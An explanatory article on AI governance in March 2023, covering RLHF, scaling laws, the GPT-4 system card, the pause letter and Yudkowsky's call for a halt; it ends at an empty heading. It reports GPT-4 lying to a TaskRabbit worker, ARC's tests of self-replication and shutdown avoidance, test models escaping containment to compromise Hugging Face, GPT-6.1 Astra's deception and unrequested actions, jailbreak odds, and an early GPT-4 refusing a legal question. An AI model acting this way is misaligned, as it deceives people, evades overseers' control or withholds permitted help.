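# AI governance in March 2023: GPT-4, the pause letter and Italy's order against ChatGPT

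## AI and its rules at the start of March 2023

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company policies for building and using artificial intelligence. In March 2023 the subject spread from specialists to general politics. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released a stronger model, GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in TIME that six months was far too short. The British government proposed to regulate AI without new legislation. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI under existing law to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

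The technology in dispute was only a few years old, and most of the law that applied to it was older.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It is a network of simple computing units, and the connections between them have adjustable strengths called weights or parameters. A large model has billions of these. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have had a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, to produce a base model. This computation is called the training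 run. The network learns whatever regularities help it predict the next token, including a fair amount of grammar and chemistry that nobody programmed in.

A base model is trained to predict how a text continues, so when asked for the capital of Peru, it may carry on with more quiz questions, as web pages often do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the prediction objective "misaligned" for this reason. Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. At OpenAI, they tried to fix the problem in the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-step method of further training in which people's rankings of answers teach a model which answers to prefer.

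1. Contractors, called labelers, write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired 40 labelers and used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and the labelers rank them. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$, so that $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$ is the predicted chance that a labeler prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. (The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) This took about 33,000 prompts.
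3. The model that came out of step 1 answers another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the weights toward answers that score well. No person rates anything at this stage. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where step 1 left it, since the reward model is only a stand-in for the labelers and a model can learn to exploit its errors.

Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. At equal size, they preferred the retrained model 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate at which the model made up information fell from 41% to 21%, but measured bias hardly changed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method aligns models with the wishes of their labelers and researchers,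 not with "human values" in any broader sense. ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, was trained with the same method. RLHF had made the models usable by anyone who could type, but how they would behave in situations unlike those the labelers had ranked remained an open question.

### Why more compute had brought more ability

Most of what a model could do came from the training run, and laboratories had learned that a run with more compute reliably gave a better model. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model.

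Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. With enough data and a model of the right size for the budget, loss followed a power law in compute $C$:

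$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C_c$ is a constant that depends on the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the compute raises that to about 7%, and a hundred times to about 9%. These gains are small for the compute used, but their regularity impressed the laboratories. The trend held across more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of bending, so a company could estimate the gain from a larger run before paying for it, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must flatten eventually.

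Compute does this only if model size and data grow too. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Alphabet's London laboratory, found that data should instead grow as fast as the model. Better algorithms also helped.

The formula predicts a model's loss, a measure of how well it guesses text, but not when the model will be able to write working code or pass a law exam. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement from Anthropic, a rival laboratory some of whose founders had worked on the scaling laws, says that more compute makes models smarter "in a predictable way", but also that large models differ in kind from small ones, with "sudden, unpredictable changes". This helps explain much of the alarm of March 2023, because a laboratory could be fairly sure that its next run would produce a more able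 model but could not list beforehand what that model would be able to do. By Anthropic's account, the compute used in the largest runs had been growing tenfold a year.

All this made the main training run the obvious place to intervene for anyone who wanted to slow AI development. Intervening there would now affect less of that development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, models have increasingly improved through further training after the main run and through computing for longer when someone uses them.

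### The competing laboratories

In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive described a multibillion-dollar investment by Microsoft in January 2023, following others in 2019 and 2021. He said Microsoft supplied capital and supercomputers while a nonprofit kept control of OpenAI. In February Google announced a chatbot, Bard, and the next day Microsoft announced one for its search engine Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. Thurrott's *Google's Bard AI Launches in Early Access Today* calls Google's announcement rushed, and a factual error in the promotional video cost Google's parent company $100 billion in market value. Google had announced LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in 2021, but it announced Bard only after ChatGPT had become a hit. Dastin (2023), in *Google begins opening access to its ChatGPT competitor Bard*, described a "sprint" across the technology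 sector after ChatGPT.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees co-founded in 2021, joined the race even though it had thought hard about the danger of racing. It trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic warned that competition could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. It also argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in the largest models, so researchers who avoid those models cannot study them. The weakness of this second argument is that any laboratory that believes itself more careful than the rest can make it. Anthropic said that if the evidence suggested that safety was close to unsolvable, it might put its efforts into "halting AI progress in the meantime".

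In February, Facebook's owner, Meta, offered its LLaMA model, including the weights, to researchers it approved case by case.

On 1 March OpenAI began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* gives the price as $0.002 per thousand tokens, a tenth of what OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models cost. On the 3rd someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop. From then on Meta could not choose who ran the model or take it back. Anthropic published its safety views on the 8th, and on the 14th, the day GPT-4 was released, it offered its model Claude to businesses on request (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). Google began letting people in the United States and Britain use Bard on the 21st (Hsiao and Collins, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, 2023). Two days later OpenAI announced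 plugins, which let ChatGPT look up current information and use other companies' online services.

### The rules that existed

Nobody in the European Union or the United States needed a licence to train a large language model. The binding law most relevant to ChatGPT was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It covers organisations that process personal data in the EU, and those outside it that offer services to people there. Such an organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. It must tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate, and respond when they ask for correction or erasure. National authorities can order it to stop and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The regulation does not mention language models, but collecting web text to train one counts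 as processing personal data, because the text contains information about many living people.

The GDPR also has a one-stop shop rule. The regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on the company's cross-border cases. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead regulator, so any national regulator can act against it directly.

The EU's planned law on AI, the AI Act, was still a draft in March 2023. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021 and the member states had agreed their position in December 2022, but the European Parliament had not yet voted on its own. The Commission's text sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It banned the riskiest uses, set heavy duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and set lighter duties for less risky ones. Providers of simple chatbots would have to make sure that people knew they were talking to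 a machine, but the text did not anticipate a general model like the one behind ChatGPT, which can draft a poem or screen job applicants. Because the scheme classified systems by their intended use, it was unclear which category such a model belonged in, or whether its developer or the business using it should carry the duties. Legislators later added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. As of late 2026 the Act applies in part. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved many of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) has the Act taking full effect in August 2028.

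The United States had no general AI statute, only voluntary guidance. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, with principles such as protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a framework for finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Older laws on consumer protection and discrimination applied to AI products, but mostly after a product had caused harm.

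### OpenAI's statement of February 2023

Whether companies held back before a training run therefore depended on what they chose to promise. OpenAI made such promises in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay Altman published on 24 February 2023. The essay defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

It mainly argues for releasing models gradually as they improve. If weaker systems reach the public first, people can find out what goes wrong while the stakes are fairly low, and governments have time to write rules. If a laboratory releases nothing until the end of development, the world may get only one chance to handle the technology well. Altman added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes planning without experience very hard. He said OpenAI would act as though the risks were existential, meaning that they threatened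 humanity's survival, and would revise its policy of continuous deployment if the harms outweighed the benefits.

The case assumes that people can learn about strong models from the failings of weak ones. Anthropic, which shared much of OpenAI's outlook, was less sure, and wrote of problems that "might only arise when AI is very advanced". The case also assumes that releases do not themselves speed up the race. Altman's essay lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might one day outweigh the benefits of release, but Google had already made its hurried announcement of Bard more than two weeks before the essay appeared.

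The essay is firmer about outside checks on release than on training. It says efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. For training, it says that "at some point" it may be important to get independent review before starting on future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast their compute grows. It also says governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. It does not specify when that point would come, who would do the reviews or what the scale would be.

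In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. Alexander thought OpenAI's statement very good of its kind, but objected, in the passage that RealClearBooks (2023) carried, that OpenAI neither apologised for its past conduct nor planned to change its present conduct, and put action off indefinitely. The complaint is fair as far as training goes, because GPT-4 had finished its training run the summer before and review before training could only have applied to its successors. But OpenAI had now put in writing that such review might become necessary, and the open letter quoted that sentence within weeks.

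The main events of the month, by date:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause |
| 29 March | TIME publishes Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide halt |
| 29 March | The British government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 30 March | The Garante adopts its order against ChatGPT, which it announces the next day |

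## GPT-4 and OpenAI's case for testing and releasing

Less than three weeks after Altman described a policy of gradual release, OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, its strongest model. On 14 March 2023 it began offering the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers and businesses. It also published a technical report on the model's abilities and a system card describing the model's risks, the tests OpenAI ran and the safeguards it added.

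### What GPT-4 could do

GPT-4's abilities look modest from late 2026, but they explain much of what people said in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT until then, on exams written for people and on standard tests for language models.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for American lawyers | about 90th percentile | about 10th |
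| LSAT, for admission to law school | about 88th percentile | about 40th |
| GRE quantitative, for graduate school | about 80th percentile | about 25th |
| AP Calculus BC (marked from 1 to 5) | 4 | 1 |
| AP English Literature (marked from 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| Hard programming problems from LeetCode | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| MMLU, multiple choice in 57 subjects | 86.4% | 70.0% |

OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. A minority of the questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower result. The results were still odd. GPT-4 outscored most aspiring lawyers but ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and did worse than GPT-3.5 on one school mathematics contest. A day after the launch, Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*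 that some machine learning experts already suspected the exam results were less impressive than they looked. A bar exam is informative about people because those who pass it can usually do much other legal work, but nobody had shown that this holds for a language model.

The report also describes an attempt to predict abilities before training. Scaling laws had so far predicted loss, and OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It then tried the same with HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, by fitting

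$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The left side is an average over the problems $P$, and it shrinks toward zero as a model solves them more reliably. Here $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. They came out close for every group except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The method needs small models that sometimes succeed. If no small model can do a task at all, there is no curve to extend, and a dangerous new ability could well be of that kind.

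Eight days after the launch, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan and colleagues at Microsoft Research went further, arguing in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They gave an early version of the model tasks that it was unlikely to have met in its training text. It managed, for example, to draw a unicorn in a language for typesetting diagrams and to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many primes. It did badly on tasks that require planning ahead, which they linked to its producing text one token at a time. Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of the model, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor.

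### Why OpenAI thought it right to release

OpenAI's case starts from the limits of what a laboratory can learn by itself. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4, but its *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges that they were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that they did not check comprehensively for all possible risks. The public is larger and more varied, and its complaints can help improve a model. ChatGPT users had flagged false answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4's reward models partly on those flags. GPT-4 then scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal tests of avoiding invented facts. Some of that gain came from a bigger model and more data, but OpenAI could hardly have achieved all of it without a chatbot in public use.

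The case for release also depended on what GPT-4 was compared with. "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said to Kahn. People were already using GPT-3.5, which invented facts more often and was easier to prompt into breaking its rules, so holding GPT-4 back would have left them with the worse model. OpenAI also ran GPT-4 on its own servers, so, unlike Meta after the LLaMA leak, it could watch for abuse, ban users and retrain the model.

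Learning from use works for failures that are frequent, visible and minor. Users notice a wrong date or an absurd refusal and report it, and the next version improves. But someone who gets useful help with a crime does not report it. OpenAI needed another way to find other kinds of failure before release, and most of the system card describes it.

### The months between training and release

OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. They did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave badly. OpenAI retrained the model on what the experts found, and the experts tried again.

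OpenAI has revised the card since the launch (the current text mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator from later in 2023), so not every line dates from March. OpenAI gave the length of the safety work as eight months in the first version and gives it as six in the current one. Six months was also the figure in the launch announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted that day.

Testers with questions about weapons compared an early version of GPT-4 with ordinary search engines. In some cases the model saved them several hours of research, but its answers were often vague or wrong, especially when they were long. In cybersecurity, it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at turning them into working attacks. According to the card, taking part in the testing was not an endorsement of OpenAI's launch plans.

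The main tool for changing the model's behaviour was RLHF. It left gaps wherever OpenAI had given its labelers vague instructions, and the gaps ran in both directions. An early GPT-4 would answer some dangerous questions. Asked where to find cheap cigarettes, it refused, on the ground that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". To fix such cases OpenAI added rule-based reward models. With the cigarette question they work like this:

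1. OpenAI picks a prompt for which it already knows the right kind of response. Buying cigarettes is legal, so this one should get an answer.
2. The model in training responds.
3. A separate copy of GPT-4 reads the prompt, the response and a multiple-choice rubric written by people. It sorts the response into a class, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer.
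4. The class determines an extra reward on top of the ordinary reward model's score. Here a safe answer earns the reward and a refusal does not. For a request for bomb-making instructions it is the other way round.
5. The training algorithm shifts the weights toward responses with a higher total.

After this training, GPT-4 warned against smoking and then suggested discount shops and duty-free. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permissible ones that were as similar as possible, and trained GPT-4 not to refuse the rewritten versions. The method is attractive because people write a rule once and the computer applies it many thousands of times. Its weakness is that GPT-4 grades its own answers, so if it fails to recognise a harmful request when answering, it may also fail to recognise it when grading.

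### What the percentages measure

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical matters or self-harm, in line with company policy 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of 100,000 sentence fragments used to provoke offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

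These are real improvements, and nothing suggests that OpenAI made them up. But the 82% comes from OpenAI's own internal evaluations (OpenAI, 2023), so outsiders could not check which prompts it used. The figure is also relative, so it could describe a fall from 50 bad answers in a hundred to 9, or from 5 to 0.9. Counting bad answers also gives a crude joke the same weight as usable advice on an attack.

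The bigger trouble is that an average over fixed prompts describes an average user. Someone who wants the model to misbehave chooses the prompts and can keep trying. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0073 and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0073)^{100} \approx 0.52$$

so a rate that sounds negligible gives a patient person better than even odds. In practice attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures and share what works. OpenAI did not pretend otherwise. The card concedes that users could still get around the safeguards, and that the base model's capacity to produce harmful content remained "latent" under the further training. OpenAI had also designed and tested most of the safeguards in English.

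The further training made GPT-4 more pleasant to use, but it also made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. On a sample of MMLU questions, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right grew from 0.7 percentage points before the training to 7.4 points afterwards.

### The replication test

OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. ARC tested whether the model could act on its own to acquire resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. A model that could do all this might escape its developer's control, a danger that no earlier chatbot had seriously raised.

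To test whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, ARC gave it a small amount of money and connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tried the model on parts of the process, such as making sensible plans, setting up another language model on a new server and hiring people for small tasks. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at autonomous replication, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of it.

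The public mostly remembers one episode, in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution. The card only outlines the exchange, so it is hard to tell how much the testers steered it. The exchange does show that GPT-4 could tell a stranger a plausible lie when the truth would have hindered its task.

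ARC's negative result may understate the model's abilities, for two reasons. ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for these tasks, which might well have made it better at them. ARC also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. Limits in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI itself wrote that ARC would have to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a "reliable judgement" of these abilities. The negative conclusion may well have been right, given how far the tested versions fell short. But OpenAI set a poor precedent by releasing the model before anyone had run the tests it said were needed.

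### The forecasts about racing

OpenAI also studied whether the launch itself would do harm. The card expands on the concern about racing in Altman's essay, saying that competition could erode safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction contests and asked how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect measurable signs of such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce racing, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

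OpenAI released GPT-4 in March anyway, and put the bar exam result in the opening paragraph of its technical report. It wrote that concern about racing was one reason it had already spent months on safety work. It also said it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet does little to slow the race once people can try a striking new ability for themselves. It called its forecasting methods experimental. The forecasters had predicted only that delay would slow the race, not that it was the best choice overall. Delay would also have postponed the benefits and whatever OpenAI learned from users.

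All of that is reasonable, but OpenAI never weighs the two sides in the card. It doesn't estimate how much a delay would have slowed competitors or explain why the launch was worth the difference. OpenAI deserves some credit for asking the question and printing an unwelcome answer, which few companies would have done, but the answer had no visible effect on the launch date.

### What OpenAI kept back

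The 98-page technical report, which includes the system card, omits details researchers would normally look for first: the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, tweeted that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI", a jab at a lab that had promised transparency when it began.

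Sutskever was franker, telling Kahn that the secrecy was primarily due to competition and that safety would become an important reason in future, as models became capable of serious harm. So in March 2023 the safety reason was mostly a forecast, though still a respectable one. Publishing how GPT-4 was built would have helped rivals catch up, and anyone who took the forecasters' warning about a race seriously had grounds to keep those details private.

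Without the dataset, outsiders could not verify how many exam questions the model had seen or whose personal information it had learned from. Without the compute figure, they had no public number for interpreting the open letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". Confidential disclosure to auditors would have addressed both of OpenAI's reasons for withholding these details, and the company said it planned to give further technical details to more third parties. Public disclosure remained limited. In a May 2024 scoring of the company's disclosures, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* gave it credit for describing how it filtered GPT-4's data but no credit on how it augmented that data.

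### From GPT-4 to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI based its decision to release GPT-4 in 2023 on an overall judgment. Sutskever said that the safeguards, the monitoring and the better test results "made us feel that it is appropriate to proceed". The system card recommended that developers should need assurance of safety above some critical threshold, but did not specify the threshold. Later that year OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework, which sets such thresholds. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, a model reaches the highest one for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. GPT-4 had been worse than existing tools at finding new flaws.

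OpenAI first applied that level in 2026, to a model called Astra, after testing itself had done harm that summer. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under new requirements. When OpenAI rated Astra "critical" on 1 September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that no model had posed such a risk before. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month but reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a handful of partners, according to Fortune (2026).

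On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray's summary of Jain's explanation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in finishing tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised actions.

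GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker was reported in its system card and did not delay its launch in 2023, but by 2026 deception in testing was part of the reason OpenAI held back a finished product. Models had changed as well as standards, since a system that works unsupervised for long periods can do far more harm by lying than a chatbot whose user reads every answer. Still, Alexander's suspicion that OpenAI would put off caution indefinitely was too strong, because the company gave up a planned release though no law required it to.

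The same events weaken an assumption behind the 2023 policy, that the danger comes when the public gets access. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI's safeguards now start earlier. An alignment evaluation can block a model even from use inside the company, and OpenAI monitors everything that internally used models do, including their written reasoning. GPT-4's system card describes no comparable safeguards for internal use.

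OpenAI still set the standard and judged whether the model had met it, and the public first heard of the decision from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's loss was also limited, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) records the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

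## The calls to pause or stop training stronger models

OpenAI alone had judged GPT-4 fit for release and would decide when to train its successor. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every laboratory to pause training models stronger than GPT-4. Two weeks after the launch, more than a thousand people had signed it.

### What the institute asked for

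The institute argued that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report and Microsoft's *Sparks* paper. It said laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also said "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to automate away all the jobs or risk losing control of civilisation. The institute concluded that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's policy, which was to release models until the harms outweighed the benefits. Altman had said that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and the institute replied that this point had arrived.

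The pause was to last at least six months and to cover the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research could go on, and products already on sale could stay there. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on:

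- new regulators for AI, and a system of auditing and certification
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic material from real
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

No laboratory knew how to show that a large model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so a six-month pause was unlikely to be enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent scientific backer of the letter, said at a press conference that six months would not suffice, "but we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

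### Who signed, and why

The letter is dated 22 March but became public on the 28th and 29th, after someone shared the embargoed text early. Hoaxers added names before the Future of Life Institute was ready to check them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, among the false signatories. Business Insider reported an early count of 1,125 signatures. By 31 March, Akhil (2023) claimed more than 30,000 in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, but the institute's own copy of 5 May gives 27,565, perhaps because it had begun verifying names. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* puts the later total at 31,810.

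Prominent signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The institute's list of notable signatories has three research scientists from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had yet to comment.

Almost none of the early signatories who responded to Struckman and Kupiec (2023) had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, the two emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. A large majority of respondents did not foresee the catastrophes that parts of the letter warn of, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or, as the neuroethicist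 Peter Reiner put it, to give companies "some cover" for being cautious. All of them thought AI was moving too fast, though their worries ranged from phishing and lost jobs to extinction.

About three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec wrote to did not contribute, and those who did may have had more doubts than the rest. Even so, the interviews are a good reason not to assume that all 30,000 signatories wanted a moratorium.

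Most Americans polled supported a pause. On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In response, 69% supported it (41% strongly), 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure. Because that wording gave only one side's reasons, YouGov tried three versions on a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens a week later. The question alone got 57% support and 22% opposition, the original wording 61% and 19%, and a version that added the critics' case 60% and 20%. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research group, found 51% for a pause and 25% against. Support may not have been strong, however, as the group also estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. None of these questions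 mentioned enforcement or what would be given up by pausing.

### Yudkowsky's case for stopping altogether

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. His article in TIME on 29 March can be set out in steps:

1. If work continues as it is, some laboratory will build an AI much smarter than people. Nobody can calculate where the critical thresholds lie, so the laboratory may cross one without noticing.
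2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. Developers cannot read the "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers they train.
3. A system that does not care about people, and is far smarter than they are, will put the matter they are made of to some other use. They could no more win that conflict than a ten-year-old could beat a top chess program.
4. A first failure is final, because nobody is left to learn from it.
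5. Making superhuman AI safe could take decades. The field took more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and safety could well take half as long.

So six months cannot close the gap, and training has to stop everywhere until people know how to do it safely.

Most of the disagreement is about the second and third steps. A system might care about people even if nobody knows how to guarantee it. RLHF had already made models behave more as people wished, at least in situations like those the labelers had ranked. Yudkowsky answers that good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a superhuman one would behave, but in the article he supports this mostly with analogies that show how badly people would lose a fight more than why there would be one. The estimate of decades is weaker still, since the time it took to build chatbots is a poor measure of how hard it is to make their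 successors safe. The fourth step is much harder to dismiss. If the first serious failure could kill everyone, OpenAI cannot rely solely on its method of learning from released models.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and track every GPU sold. They would cap the compute for any training run and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the member states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war.

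Yudkowsky did not advocate nuclear strikes or violence by individuals, though some readers thought he had. In notes of 30 and 31 March he wrote that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the country whose data centre had been hit. He wanted states to use lawful force, like that behind any law or treaty. He meant this to apply even to countries that had never signed the agreement, including nuclear powers, and conceded that this would be extraordinary. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

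Does the use of force follow from the premises? Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a strike lowers the chance of human extinction, $q$ the chance that it starts a nuclear war, and $k$ the number of times worse extinction would be than that war. Leaving aside the deaths from the strike itself, it is worth the risk if

$$k\,\Delta > q$$

If the data centre would otherwise certainly kill everyone, and nobody else is building one, $\Delta$ is near 1 and the strike passes whatever $q$ is. But suppose a government puts the danger from the data centre at 5% and expects the other country to rebuild in secret four times out of five. Then $\Delta$ is 1%. With $k$ at 10, that government should hold back unless the chance of nuclear war is below 10%, and bombing a nuclear power could well be riskier than that.

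One can accept that AI might cause extinction and still reject Yudkowsky's argument for an airstrike. It depends on his open assumptions that the danger is nearly certain and that an alliance has already stopped almost everyone else. He had a fair point that if allied countries would attack, their rivals should know beforehand, since wars can start when one side misjudges what the other will do. His precedent, Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, is less convincing. Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and historians dispute whether the raid slowed its weapons programme or drove it underground.

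### The objection about present harms

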